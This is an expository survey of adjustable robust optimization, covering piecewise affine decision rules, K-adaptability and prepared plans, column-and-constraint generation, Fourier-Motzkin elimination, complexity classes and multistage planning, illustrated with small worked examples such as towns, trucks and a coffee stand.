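If $Z$ has finitely many corners, some piecewise affine rule is optimal in a covering problem, but it may need exponentially many pieces. Bertsimas and Caramanis proved that finding the best pieces is NP-hard even with only two. To avoid this search, Ben-Tal, El Housni and Goyal look for a simplex with corners $\beta e_1,\dots,\beta e_m$ and $\beta v$, where $e_i$ is the scenario in which only place $i$ needs a unit and $v$ is some scenario in $Z$. The simplex must *dominate* $Z$, which means that for every $h$ in $Z$ it contains a point at least as large as $h$ in every component.

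The adjustable problem over the simplex is a small linear program, with one response for each of the $m+1$ corners. Let $\hat x$ be its here-and-now decision and $\hat y$ its responses. The plan for the original set is then $x = 2\hat x$ with

$$y(h) = \hat y(\beta v) + \sum_{i=1}^m \frac{\max(h_i-\beta v_i,\,0)}{\beta}\; \hat y(\beta e_i).$$

The response $\hat y(\beta v)$ is fixed and covers each need up to the threshold $\beta v_i$. The rest of the rule responds in proportion to the amount by which each need exceeds its threshold. Since the simplex lies inside $Z$ enlarged by the factor $\beta$, the adjustable cost over the simplex is at most $\beta$ times the adjustable cost over $Z$. The weights in the sum add up to at most 1, so the rule costs at most twice as much as the simplex solution, and therefore at most $2\beta$ times the adjustable cost over $Z$.

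For 10,000 needs whose squares add up to at most 1, the construction gives $v_i=0.01$ and $\beta=5$. The fixed response covers the first 0.05 of every need. The total excess is largest when 100 places need 0.1 each, and it is then $100\times 0.05=5$, the most the weights allow. The guaranteed factor is 10, and for $m$ needs in a set of this form it is $m^{1/4}$. Affine rules have a guarantee of order $\sqrt m$, which is 100 here before constants. The piecewise rule can also be computed with only a linear program, while the affine rule requires a second-order cone program.

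For budgeted sets the ranking reverses. If each need is at most 1 and the needs add up to $\sqrt m$, the piecewise rule can lose a factor of order $\sqrt m$, much more than affine rules can. This is possible because the piecewise formula does not include affine rules as a special case.

Thomä and colleagues extended the construction to many stages by requiring that the point covering the data revealed so far not depend on later data. The cost of their rules is at most of order $\sqrt m$ times the adjustable optimum. They know of no earlier guarantee for general multistage sets whose data are linked across stages. In their experiments, they computed these rules orders of magnitude faster than affine rules, often with similar or better costs. The rules are too cautious when some uncertain numbers affect the cost much more than others. A further optimization step makes them less cautious but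 takes more time.

### Decisions that are yes or no

None of these rules can make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to send a truck, open a ward or switch on a generator. A nonconstant affine function on a convex set takes every value between its smallest and its largest, so a rule that sends no truck for some data and one truck for other data would also send 0.4 trucks for some data in between. If a decision must be 0 or 1 for all data in such a set, an affine rule for it must be constant.

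Suppose the needs of ten towns can be any amounts that add up to at most one unit. Early stock costs 1 per unit, and a truck costs a flat 3 and carries up to one unit. With constant rules, the planner must either stock a full unit in a town or send a truck there every time, so the best plan costs 10. A planner who reacts to the needs can stock half a unit in each town and send a truck wherever the need exceeds one half. Two towns cannot both need more than half a unit, so one truck is enough and the cost is $5+3=8$. This is optimal because, to manage with $k$ trucks, the stocks of any $k+1$ towns must add up to at least one unit. The total stock is therefore at least $10/(k+1)$, and $10/(k+1)+3k$ is smallest at $k=1$.

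The truck rule compares the data with a threshold. In 2015, Bertsimas and Georghiou developed rules of this type that set a decision to 0 or 1 based on the sign of a piecewise linear function. A simpler approach limits how many different responses the planner may use.

### Preparing $K$ plans

In *finite adaptability*, which Bertsimas and Caramanis introduced in 2010, the planner divides $Z$ into $K$ regions and fixes one response for each. In *K-adaptability*, which Hanasusanto, Kuhn and Wiesemann studied in 2015 for yes-or-no decisions, the planner prepares $K$ complete plans and picks the best of them once the data are known:

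$$\min_{x,\,y^1,\dots,y^K}\ \max_{\zeta\in Z}\ \min_{k=1,\dots,K}\ C(x,y^k,\zeta).$$

As before, $C$ is infinite if a plan violates a constraint. Rezaei, Wei and Han (2026), in *Scalable Finite Adaptability via Polyhedral Partition and Learning*, point out that the two descriptions are equivalent if the planner may choose the regions freely. Any rule for picking among $K$ plans divides the data into $K$ regions, and any such division determines which plan to pick. They compare the approach to contingency planning, in which an organization checks a short list of responses in advance so that it can act quickly.

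In the town example, suppose now that needs come in whole units, so that either no town needs anything or one town needs one unit. There are ten towns and a late unit costs 3. If the planner stocks $s$ towns and divides the other $10-s$ among $K$ shipping plans as evenly as possible, the longest plan serves $\lceil (10-s)/K\rceil$ towns (the fraction rounded up), and the worst-case cost is

$$s + 3\left\lceil \frac{10-s}{K}\right\rceil.$$

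| Prepared plans ($K$) | Towns stocked ($s$) | Units in the longest plan | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

One plan gives the static cost, and ten plans give the adjustable cost. Two plans are no better than one. Leaving one more town per plan without stock saves $K$ units of stock but adds one late unit to each plan, at a cost of 3, so prepared plans only pay off when $K$ is greater than 3. (In this example the affine rule $y=h$ also costs 3 and always sends whole units, because the needs themselves are 0 or 1.)

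The number of plans needed for full adaptability can grow quickly. If two of the ten towns may need a unit at the same time, the adjustable cost is 6. To match it, the planner must keep no stock and have a separate plan for each of the 45 pairs of towns. If the single unit of need can be split among the towns in any proportions, no finite number of plans reaches the adjustable cost of 3, because each split needs a different shipment.

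Far fewer plans are enough when only the costs of the late decisions are uncertain. *Approximation Algorithms for Min-max-min Robust Optimization and K-Adaptability under Objective Uncertainty* (2021) starts from the fact that $n+1$ plans then suffice, where $n$ is the number of late decisions, and looks for smaller numbers that are nearly as good. The argument for $n+1$ is short if $Z$ is convex, closed and bounded and costs are linear in the data. Suppose the planner could mix plans, as if half a truck could go each way. By the minimax theorem, some fixed mixture has a worst-case cost equal to the adjustable optimum. Any mixture in $n$ dimensions is a weighted average of at most $n+1$ plans. For any data, the cheapest of these plans costs no more than their weighted average, so it is enough to prepare them and pick the cheapest once the data are known.

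For example, suppose route A has length $a$ and route B has length $4-a$, where $a$ lies between 1 and 3. A planner who must commit to one route in advance can guarantee only a length of at most 3. The two lengths always average 2, so a planner who prepares both routes and takes the shorter one once $a$ is known never travels more than 2.

The same idea makes the problem computable. Let $Z$ be the set $G\zeta\le g$, and let plan $k$ cost $\zeta^\top y^k$. For fixed plans, linear programming duality turns the worst case of the cheapest plan into

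$$\min_{\lambda,\,\mu\ge 0} \Big\{\, g^\top\lambda \;:\; G^\top\lambda = \sum_k \mu_k y^k,\ \ \sum_k\mu_k=1 \Big\},$$

where the multipliers $\mu_k$ are the weights of the mixture. The plans are also unknown, so the products $\mu_k y^k_i$ are not linear. *Network Flow Models for Robust Binary Optimization with Selective Adaptability* (2024) outlines the remedy, following Hanasusanto, Kuhn and Wiesemann. Because $y_i^k$ is 0 or 1, one can replace each product by a new variable $w_i^k\ge 0$ with

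$$w_i^k\le y_i^k,\qquad w_i^k\le \mu_k,\qquad w_i^k\ge \mu_k+y_i^k-1.$$

These inequalities force $w_i^k$ to equal $\mu_k$ when $y_i^k=1$ and 0 when $y_i^k=0$. The result is a linear program with some yes-or-no variables, which standard solvers accept.

The problem is harder when the constraints are uncertain, because even finding the worst case for a given list of plans becomes intractable. El Housni and Goyal also found that when the constraint coefficients are uncertain, no division of $Z$ into a number of regions that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem does significantly better in general than a single static plan. According to *The complexity landscape of robust (integer) linear programming* (2026), when the number of plans is part of the input, finding the best list is at least as hard as the two-stage problem itself if either the set of possible data or the set of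 possible responses is finite.

### Choosing where to split

Postek and den Hertog, and independently Bertsimas and Dunning, proposed in 2016 building the regions step by step. Romeijnders and Postek (2018), in *Piecewise constant decision rules via branch-and-bound based scenario detection*, describe the common procedure. The planner solves the static problem, splits $Z$ in two with a hyperplane, and solves again with a separate response for each region and the same $x$ for both. The planner keeps splitting regions until the gain is too small or time runs out.

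To lower the worst-case cost, a split must separate *critical scenarios*. For continuous decisions, the dual multipliers of the static problem identify a finite list of scenarios that are enough on their own to produce the static cost. If all of them remain in one region, that region's response must still withstand them all, so the worst-case cost cannot fall.

Separating critical scenarios is necessary to lower the cost, but it may not be enough. The example with whole-unit needs has ten critical scenarios, one for each town. Splitting them into two groups of five leaves the cost at 10, and so does adding a third region. The cost first falls with four regions, so a planner who stopped at the first split that brought no gain would miss all the savings.

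The duality argument fails when decisions must be integers. One can drop this requirement and use the critical scenarios of the relaxed problem, but these may be useless. In the two-route example, the relaxed plan takes half of each route and costs 2. The scenario $a=2$ alone forces this cost, since both routes then have length 2. There is only one critical scenario, so there is no pair to separate, yet splitting would reduce the cost of the integer plan from 3 to 2.

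Romeijnders and Postek take the scenarios from the solver's search. Integer programs are usually solved by *branch and bound*. The solver first drops the whole-number requirement. If a yes-or-no decision then comes out as a fraction, it examines the cases "no" and "yes" separately and splits them again where necessary. The method picks a group of cases that together contain every integer plan and whose relaxed costs are each at least as high as the static optimum. It then collects the critical scenarios of these cases. As long as these scenarios stay in one region, no integer plan for that region can cost less than the static optimum.

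In the route example, the critical scenario is $a=3$ if the planner takes A and $a=1$ if the planner takes B. Splitting the interval at 2 separates these scenarios, and taking A below 2 and B above it gives the optimal cost of 2. Solving the static problem also identifies the critical scenarios, so finding them needs no extra search. On a route-planning problem, this general method did better than the rule that Postek and den Hertog had designed specifically for that problem.

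### Learning the regions

Rezaei and colleagues note that for 30 projects and four uncertain factors, exact methods for $K=4$ run into a two-hour limit on most test problems. Their own method gives up exactness and learns the regions from examples:

1. Sample some hundreds or thousands of scenarios and assign them to $K$ groups. One version solves this assignment as an integer program. A faster version starts with $K$ plans, gives each scenario to its cheapest plan, finds the best plan for each group, and repeats until the cost stops falling.
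2. Train a classifier to predict a scenario's group. Both types they use, support vector machines and decision trees, separate the groups with hyperplanes, which therefore divide all of $Z$ into regions.
3. Solve a static robust problem for each region, all in parallel.
4. Optionally, improve the regions and the plans in turn, holding one fixed while optimizing the other.

The third step considers every scenario in a region, not only the sampled ones, so a badly trained classifier can raise the cost but cannot make a plan unsafe. The method has no guarantee on the loss for a given number of regions. (*Learning Scenario Reduction for Two-Stage Robust Optimization with Discrete Uncertainty* (2026) uses learning differently, to estimate how much each scenario in a finite list matters for the two-stage problem.)

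They compared it with a heuristic that adds one plan at a time, from *K-Adaptability in Two-Stage Mixed-Integer Robust Optimization* (Subramanyam and colleagues, 2017). For the first two problems, they used ten random instances of each size. $K$ ranged up to 10. The table shows the version that uses support vector machines and the faster grouping method but skips the fourth step.

| Problem | Measure | Existing heuristic | Learned regions |
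|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, 100 nodes, uncertain lengths | Share of the gap between static and adjustable cost closed | 96% in 2,378 s | 15% in 108 s |
| Choosing among 50 projects, uncertain costs and profits | Increase in guaranteed profit over the static plan | 82% in 8,696 s | 85% in 21 s |
| Scheduling 50 project stages, uncertain durations | Reduction in worst-case duration | 0% in 1.4 s | 1.9% in 10 s |

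For shortest paths, where only the objective is uncertain, the existing heuristic was far better, and the fourth step raised the learned regions' share only to about 30%. When constraints were uncertain too, learning had the advantage on large problems. It handled 5,000 projects in about 30 seconds with a gain of 74%, while the heuristic has no reported results for 100 projects or more. With only five projects, the heuristic gained 127% and the learned regions 41%. The classifier often produces more than $K$ regions, so some of the advantage may come from using more plans. The experiments include no here-and-now decisions, so they test only how good the responses are.

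The scheduling results look modest, and one can calculate how much more was possible. Each of the $m$ stages consists of two parallel tasks that last $\xi_l$ and $1-\xi_l$, so the stage takes

$$\max(\xi_l,\,1-\xi_l) = \tfrac12 + \big|\xi_l-\tfrac12\big|.$$

The deviations $|\xi_l-\tfrac12|$ add up to at most one half over all stages. A static schedule must allow a full unit of time for every stage and lasts $m$, while a schedule that fully adapts lasts at most $(m+1)/2$. For 50 stages this is 25.5 instead of 50, a reduction of 49%, and the best of the four versions of the learning method achieved 3.7%. (For three stages the largest possible reduction is 33%, so the reported 52 points that the fourth step adds to an initial 18% in one version must be on a different scale or contain an error.)

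Apart from the constant $\tfrac12$ per stage and the scale of the deviations, this example is the same as the machine example. Affine rules do no better than the static schedule. But start times need not be whole numbers, so the planner can use a rule that is affine in the positive and negative parts of $\xi_l-\tfrac12$. This rule achieves 25.5 and requires solving only one linear program.

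## Solving the adjustable problem exactly, and how hard that is

Affine rules, piecewise rules and prepared plans all limit how the planner may respond, so the cost they guarantee can be higher than necessary. An exact method allows every response. The proof with logical puzzles showed that no efficient exact method is likely to exist for all adjustable problems, but some exact methods solve many problems of moderate size.

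### Deviations that share uncertain numbers

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski compare the static and adjustable versions of a common fitting problem. The planner chooses $x$ to keep the total $\sum_i |a_i^\top x - b_i|$ small while the $b_i$ are uncertain, and analysis variables $y_i$ measure the deviations. If the planner fixes the $y_i$ in advance, the problem is a small linear program. If the $y_i$ may depend on the data, they state that the problem is NP-hard, because the maximum-cut problem reduces to it.

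In their example, each $b_i$ varies independently between $-1$ and 1, which makes the adjustable problem easy. All deviations can reach their largest values, $|a_i^\top x|+1$, at the same time, so the static linear program gives the right answer. The problem becomes hard when several deviations depend on the same uncertain numbers.

Suppose a network connects some stations by lines, and the level $\zeta_i$ at station $i$ can be anything between $-1$ and 1. Once the levels are known, the planner pays the difference between the two ends of every line, for a total cost of $\sum |\zeta_i-\zeta_j|$ over all lines. A static plan must allow for a difference of 2 on each line. In the adjustable problem, the cost is convex in the levels, so the worst case lies at a corner, where every station is at $-1$ or 1 and a line costs 2 if its ends differ. Finding the worst case means dividing the stations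 into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. This is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard even to approximate beyond a certain accuracy.

With three stations, all connected to each other, at most two of the three lines can run between the groups. The adjustable cost is therefore 4, and the static cost is 6. Affine rules also give a cost of 6, for the same reason as in the machine example. The planner makes no here-and-now decisions in this problem, so the only difficulty is finding the worst scenario.

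### Whole-number decisions and the third level

A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that is easy to check, such as an assignment that satisfies all the clauses of a logical puzzle. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has such a proof. The adjustable problem is to decide whether there is a decision $x$ such that, for every $\zeta$ in $Z$, there is a response $y$ that satisfies the constraints and keeps the cost below a given limit. Problems with three alternating parts of this kind, followed by an easy check, make up the third level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, written $\Sigma_3^p$. Problems with only the first two parts make up the second level, and NP is the first.

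Some adjustable problems belong to a lower level than the question suggests. If $y$ is continuous, a linear program quickly answers the last part of the question, leaving two parts. If $x$ is also continuous, a "no" answer has a short proof. For each scenario, the decisions $x$ that keep the cost within the limit form a convex set. By Helly's theorem, if no $x$ in $n$ dimensions belongs to all these sets, then some $n+1$ of them have no point in common. The corresponding $n+1$ scenarios therefore prove that no plan exists, and one linear program can check them.

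*The complexity landscape of robust (integer) linear programming* gives this classification for uncertainty sets described by linear inequalities:

| Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Static, all decisions continuous | efficiently solvable |
| Static, whole-number decisions | NP-complete |
| Two-stage, all decisions continuous | coNP-complete |
| Two-stage, whole-number decisions now, continuous decisions later | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
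| Two-stage, whole-number decisions now and later, all within known limits | $\Sigma_3^p$-complete |

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and one can efficiently translate every other problem in the class into it. No algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs, if the planner's decisions can also change the uncertainty set and whole-number decisions have no upper limit.

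Such results used to be proved one problem at a time. Grüne, Johannes and colleagues (2026), in *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems*, prove completeness for a family of problems at once, including 26 classical ones such as the travelling salesman and knapsack problems. In their two-stage version, the planner chooses some elements now, for example some legs of a tour. An adversary then blocks a limited number of the elements that become available later, and the planner completes the solution with those left unblocked. Many standard proofs of NP-completeness match the elements of one problem's solutions with those of another's. This match still holds when an adversary blocks some of the elements, so the old proofs carry over to the two-stage versions.

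All these two-stage problems are $\Sigma_3^p$-complete. If the levels of the polynomial hierarchy are distinct, as most complexity theorists believe, these problems cannot be written as integer programs of reasonable size, and they would remain hard even with a solver that answered every integer program instantly. Each further stage adds one move by the adversary and one by the planner, so a $k$-stage problem is complete for level $2k-1$ of the hierarchy. If the number of stages is part of the input, the problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory but possibly a huge amount of time. These results describe the hardest cases, and a particular problem can be much easier.

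### Sets generated by a few scenarios

In 2008, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski knew of only two general cases in which one can solve adjustable linear programs efficiently, and they found neither very interesting. The first is constraint-wise uncertainty, where waiting gains nothing. In the second, recourse is fixed and the uncertainty set consists of all weighted averages of a short list of scenarios $\zeta^1,\dots,\zeta^S$. Weighted averages of the responses also work between the scenarios, so the program that gave a lower bound for a finite choice of scenarios now gives the exact adjustable cost. It contains one copy of the later decisions for each scenario, and the number of uncertain quantities hardly matters. If a planner uses the weighted averages of the last 100 years' demand records as the uncertainty set, the program has 100 copies, whether each record contains 12 numbers or 365. The plan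 then withstands every mixture of past years, but not a year with higher total demand than any of them.

Checking only the corners is reliable only if the later decisions are continuous. In the example with ten towns and trucks at a flat price of 3, at most one town needs a full unit at each corner, so checking only the corners gives a cost of 3 for one truck. But half-unit needs in two towns require two trucks, and the true optimum is 8. The average of two whole-number responses need not be a whole number, so averaging the responses at the corners may not give a usable response in between.

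### Adding scenarios one at a time

Most uncertainty sets have too many corners to list, but few of them usually determine the best plan. *Column-and-constraint generation* looks for these few. Zeng and Zhao published the method in 2013, after a preprint, *Solving Two-stage Robust Optimization Problems by A Constraint-and-Column Generation Method* (2011). It has four steps:

1. Take a short list of scenarios, perhaps just one, and solve the program that has one copy of the later decisions for each. Its optimal value is a lower bound on the adjustable cost. Let $\theta$ be the highest cost of the later decisions in these scenarios.
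2. Keep the resulting $x$ and find the scenario in which the best response to it costs the most. The cost of $x$ in that scenario is an upper bound, because the planner can guarantee it.
3. If the lowest upper bound found so far equals the lower bound, stop. The plan that gave this upper bound is optimal.
4. Otherwise, add the new scenario to the program with its own copy of the later decisions, and return to step 1.

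The name refers to step 4, which adds both variables (columns) and constraints.

Consider two towns, where town 1 may need up to 2 units, town 2 up to 1 unit, and both together at most 2. Stock costs 1 per unit and late deliveries cost 1.5. The static plan provides 2 units for town 1 and 1 unit for town 2, for a cost of 3. Starting from the scenario without any need, the method goes through three rounds:

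| Round | Scenarios in the program | Stock in towns 1 and 2 | Lower bound | Worst needs for this stock | Cost of this plan | Lowest upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | (2, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 0), (2, 0) | 2, 0 | 2 | (1, 1) | 3.5 | 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1) | 1, 0 | 2.5 | (2, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the second round, the program includes only the danger to town 1, so the planner stocks 2 units there and is unprepared for a need in town 2. With both dangers in the program, the best plan is to stock a single unit in town 1, because that unit is useful in both bad scenarios and a second would be useful in only one. When several scenarios are equally bad, as in the first round, it doesn't matter in this example which one the solver returns.

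If the worst scenario in step 2 is already in the program, then $\theta$ covers its cost and the two bounds meet. Each round that does not end the search therefore adds a new scenario. If the solver always returns a corner of $Z$, the method stops after finitely many rounds, often far fewer than the number of corners. For ten towns of which one may need a unit, with a late price of 3, the upper bound is 3 from the first round, and the lower bound rises from 0 to 3 once the scenarios of three towns have been added.

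Older Benders-type methods add one inequality per round, derived from the prices in the worst scenario. In the first round of the example, a valid inequality of this kind is $\theta\ge 1.5\,(2-x_1-x_2)$. The planner could satisfy it by stocking town 2, which does nothing for a need in town 1. A full copy of the later decisions rules this out because it includes the deliveries to each town. If a scenario makes the current plan infeasible, the method adds that scenario in the same way, while Benders-type methods need a separate kind of inequality. On a problem of locating facilities and transporting goods, Zeng and Zhao found their method an order of magnitude faster than a Benders-type method.

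Step 2 is the hard part. Linear programming duality turns the search for the worst scenario into a single maximization, but its objective multiplies the uncertain data by unknown prices. In the town example, the best price is always either 0 or 1.5, so one can replace the products with new variables that have linear limits, as in the calculation of prepared plans, and get an integer program. For the network of stations, step 2 is the maximum-cut problem.

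If the later decisions must be whole numbers, the duality argument fails, and the program in step 1 grows by a full set of whole-number variables every round. Lefebvre, Schmidt and Thürauf (2023), in *Column Generation in Column-and-Constraint Generation for Adjustable Robust Optimization*, report that such programs quickly become too large to solve to optimality in reasonable time. Some newer versions save time by solving the steps only approximately. Tsang, Shehadeh and Curtis (2022), in *An inexact column-and-constraint generation method to solve two-stage robust optimization problems*, allow errors in step 1 and go back to reduce them when necessary, so the method still provably stops. *A fast approximate column-and-constraint generation method for two-stage robust mixed-integer programs* (2025) treats finite lists of scenarios. It limits the time spent on hard second-stage problems and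 stops solving them early when the planner needs only a given overall accuracy. It was developed for cases where even the response to a single scenario is hard to compute, such as planning delivery routes from depots that are still to be chosen.

Exact methods are rare for problems with more than two stages. In *Two-stage and Lagrangian Dual Decision Rules for Multistage Adaptive Robust Optimization*, Daryalal, Arslan and Bodur (2023) impose decision rules on only some of the later decisions, chosen so that a two-stage problem remains, to which they can apply column-and-constraint generation.

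### Eliminating the later decisions

Zhen, den Hertog and Sim (2016), in *Adjustable Robust Optimization via Fourier-Motzkin Elimination*, remove the later decisions from the problem. They use a technique for linear inequalities that Fourier introduced in 1826 and Motzkin rediscovered in 1936. Take one later decision $y$. With fixed recourse, each constraint that contains $y$ sets either a lower limit $L_i$ or an upper limit $U_j$ for it. The limits depend on $x$, the data and the other later decisions. In a given scenario a suitable $y$ exists exactly when

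$$L_i\le U_j \quad\text{for every pair } (i,j),$$

so one can replace the constraints on $y$ by these inequalities. After the planner has eliminated all the later decisions in this way, a static robust problem remains, and it has the same optimal $x$ as the adjustable one.

In the last example, the deliveries satisfy $y_i\ge 0$, $y_i\ge h_i-x_i$ and $1.5\,(y_1+y_2)\le\theta$. Eliminating first $y_1$ and then $y_2$ gives

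$$\theta\ge 0,\quad \theta\ge 1.5(h_1-x_1),\quad \theta\ge 1.5(h_2-x_2),\quad \theta\ge 1.5(h_1+h_2-x_1-x_2).$$

We can now use the worst-case data for each inequality separately. The largest values of $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_1+h_2$ are 2, 1 and 2. Minimizing $x_1+x_2+\theta$ again gives one unit of stock in town 1 and a cost of 2.5. The last inequality is redundant because stock is never negative, so the second one implies it.

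With $m$ towns there are $2^m$ inequalities, one for each group of towns. Growth can be even faster in general, because eliminating a variable with $k$ lower limits and $l$ upper limits produces $kl$ new constraints. Twenty constraints, half of each kind, become 100. If the constraints keep dividing evenly, the next two eliminations produce 2,500 and then more than 1.5 million.

Zhen and colleagues slow this growth by removing redundant constraints after each step. Finding all of them can be as hard as the original problem, so their test compares a constraint with only some of the others. They tried it on a group of stores that stock goods before they know demand and can later move goods between stores. For $N$ stores there are $N^2$ later decisions. These are averages over ten random cases:

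| Stores | Later decisions eliminated | Constraints without removal | Constraints with removal | Time for removal (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 of 16 | 43,594 | 31 | 10 |
| 5 | 25 of 25 | out of memory | 127 | 347 |
| 10 | 19 of 100 | 31,560 | 180 | 24 |
| 10 | 22 of 100 | out of memory | 343 | 624 |

For ten stores, the computer ran out of memory before eliminating 25 of the 100 decisions. In such cases the planner can stop early and use affine rules for the remaining decisions. Each elimination never raises the guaranteed cost, but the cost may fall slowly. With the ten machines whose drifts add up to at most 1, affine rules cost 10, and they still cost 10 after one elimination. Each further elimination lowers the cost by 1, so it reaches the true optimum of 1 only after all ten decisions are eliminated. Eliminating all ten creates 1,024 constraints, and in the worst case they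 all require the same thing, a total of at least 1.

Elimination also shows what optimal rules look like. Eliminating all the later decisions except $y$ leaves, for the optimal $x$, finitely many limits on $y$, each an affine function of the data. The largest lower limit is an optimal rule for $y$ that is convex and piecewise affine, and the smallest upper limit is an optimal rule that is concave and piecewise affine. Reversing the eliminations gives piecewise affine rules for the other decisions, although these need not be convex or concave. The result holds for uncertainty sets of any shape, but it does not limit the number of pieces, so it gives no efficient way to find the rules.

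In multistage problems, one first eliminates the decision based on the most data. If some data are still unknown when this decision is made, the same value must satisfy its lower and upper limits for every possible outcome of those data. So no lower limit can exceed any upper limit, even when the two are calculated with different values for the unknown data, as long as they use the same values for the data already known.

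### Generating prices instead of scenarios

These methods have more in common than their steps suggest. In a covering problem, duality turns the cost of the best response into a maximum over prices $\pi$. The later cost $\theta$ must then satisfy

$$\theta\ge (h-Ax)^\top\pi \quad\text{for every scenario } h \text{ in } Z \text{ and every corner } \pi \text{ of the price set.}$$

Column-and-constraint generation uses a few scenarios and covers all the prices for each by including a copy of the later decisions. A Benders-type method adds one pair of a scenario and a price corner at a time. Elimination writes out all the price corners, usually with many redundant constraints, and pairs each corner with its worst scenario. In the town example, the price corners correspond one-to-one with the groups of towns, with a price of 1.5 for towns in the group and 0 for the others.

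Qi and Yang instead use all the scenarios but only a few price corners, adding a corner when the current plan violates its constraint. They also use Helly's theorem to prove that the number of price corners needed to determine the optimal cost is at most the number of variables in the program for the here-and-now decisions. Their model guards against a family of probability distributions, so these variables include both the here-and-now decisions and some that account for the worst distribution. The price set does not depend on $x$, so a corner found for one plan remains useful for the next, while a scenario that is worst for one plan may be harmless for another. Qi and Yang suggest this may be why their method usually needs fewer rounds.

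They tested the method on planning relief supplies. The planner stocks depots before demand is known, and afterwards ships supplies, buys more or pays others to cover a zone. The problem is distributionally robust, so the planner minimizes the worst expected cost over all distributions with a given mean and a limited average deviation from it. Each method had 1,200 seconds per run and had to come within 0.01% of the optimum. The table gives median times. For the two generating methods, the medians include only the runs that succeeded.

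| Method | 4 depots, 6 zones | 4 depots, 6 zones, US map | 5 depots, 8 zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating price corners | 8 of 10 runs, 19 s | 9 of 10 runs, 77 s | 6 of 10 runs, 135 s |
| Column-and-constraint generation | 2 of 10 runs, 559 s | 1 of 10 runs, 1,071 s | no runs |
| Listing all corners of the uncertainty set, divided at the means | 1.7 s | 2.3 s | 27.7 s |
| Affine rules | 0.06 s, 10.5% gap | 0.07 s, 17.5% gap | 0.08 s, 10.0% gap |

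The new method clearly beat column-and-constraint generation here, but at these sizes listing the corners was faster than both. The number of corners grows exponentially, and in further tests with more uncertain numbers, listing them exceeded the memory or time limit, while the new method still found solutions with small gaps. These results come from one type of problem that involves probabilities, so they may not hold for purely worst-case planning.

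In the 23 runs that reached the target, an average of 8.4 price corners was enough to determine the optimal cost, but describing the cost of the best response in every scenario took 74.9. In one of the largest problems, the numbers were 10 and 223. Finding the best here-and-now decision can thus be much easier than writing down the best rule for later decisions. A planner who has time to solve one linear program after the data arrive does not need the rule. Where responses must be quick and frequent, as in power system operation, computing the rule in advance may be worth the effort.

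## Many stages, replanning and plans that stay consistent

If data arrive only once, the planner can then solve one more linear program instead of using a decision rule. With several rounds of data, the planner can solve the problem again after each round, so it is less obvious what requirements the first solution has to meet.

### One worst case inside another

Suppose the planner fixes $x$, learns $\zeta_1$, chooses $y_2$, learns $\zeta_2$ and finally chooses $y_3$. With known unit costs, the problem is

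$$\min_{x}\Big\{ c^\top x + \max_{\zeta_1\in Z_1}\ \min_{y_2}\Big\{ d_2^\top y_2 + \max_{\zeta_2\in Z_2(\zeta_1)}\ \min_{y_3}\ d_3^\top y_3 \Big\}\Big\},$$

where each minimum covers only decisions that satisfy the constraints, given the earlier decisions and data. $Z_1$ contains the possible values of $\zeta_1$, and

$$Z_2(\zeta_1) = \{\, \zeta_2 : (\zeta_1,\zeta_2)\in Z \,\}$$

contains the values of $\zeta_2$ that are still possible after $\zeta_1$. Delage and Iancu call this slicing the uncertainty set, and compare it to conditioning a probability distribution on past events. If the needs of two towns add up to at most one unit and the first town reports 0.7, the slice for the second town runs from 0 to 0.3.

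The order of the operators enforces non-anticipativity. Because the minimum over $y_2$ comes before the maximum over $\zeta_2$, the same $y_2$ must leave a feasible $y_3$ for every $\zeta_2$ in the slice.

Delage and Iancu give the example of a coffee stand that opens for one morning. The owner buys $x$ units of 100 cups before opening at a cost of 1 per unit, and can buy more halfway through the morning at 4 per unit. Each unit short at the end costs 10. Demand in each half of the morning is expected to be one unit but can be anywhere from zero to two. The owner assumes that the amounts by which the two demands exceed one unit add up to at most one. After a first demand $d_1$, the second demand can therefore reach 2 if $d_1\le 1$, and $3-d_1$ otherwise.

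The owner can solve this problem backwards. Halfway through, $x-d_1$ units are left, and a late unit costs less than a shortage, so it is best to buy enough for the largest demand still possible. Demand over the whole morning can then reach $2+d_1$ if $d_1\le1$, and 3 otherwise, so the most the owner may need to buy late is $3-x$ units. The worst-case cost is

$$x + 4\max(3-x,\,0),$$

which is smallest at $x=3$. The owner buys three units at the start and none later, for a total cost of 3.

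### Methods for more than two stages

This backward calculation is *dynamic programming*. For a warehouse with stock $s$, order cost $c_t$ and storage or shortage cost $h_t$, let $J_t$ be the lowest worst-case cost from period $t$ onwards. Then

$$J_t(s,\text{past}) = \min_{y}\Big\{ c_t y + \max_{\zeta_t\in Z_t(\text{past})}\big\{ h_t(s') + J_{t+1}(s',\ \text{past with }\zeta_t) \big\}\Big\}, \qquad s'=s+y-\zeta_t,$$

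and $J$ is zero after the last period. The difficulty is the size of "past". Delage and Iancu point out that if $Z$ is a box, the stock alone is enough, because earlier demands do not affect what can still happen. For a budgeted set, the planner also has to know how much of the budget earlier deviations have used up. For a general set the planner needs the entire history. In the last of 24 periods this means 24 numbers, and a table with only ten values for each would have $10^{24}$ entries. Even with a box, the production problem from 2004 needs four numbers, the stock and the remaining yearly capacity of each factory.

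Decision rules avoid such tables, but the alternatives to affine rules often scale badly with the number of stages. Thomä and colleagues observe that methods splitting $Z$ into regions scale exponentially. If the planner distinguishes only high and low demand in each period, the last of 24 decisions has $2^{23}$ possible histories, or more than eight million.

The two-stage rules of Daryalal and colleagues keep more flexibility. In a production problem without yearly limits, for instance, a planner could use an affine rule to set each period's total output and leave the division among the factories free. Once the rule fixes the totals, the best division in one period does not depend on later demand. The planner can therefore treat all the divisions as if they were chosen after all demand was revealed at once, which leaves a two-stage problem. This method also allows whole-number decisions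 in later stages.

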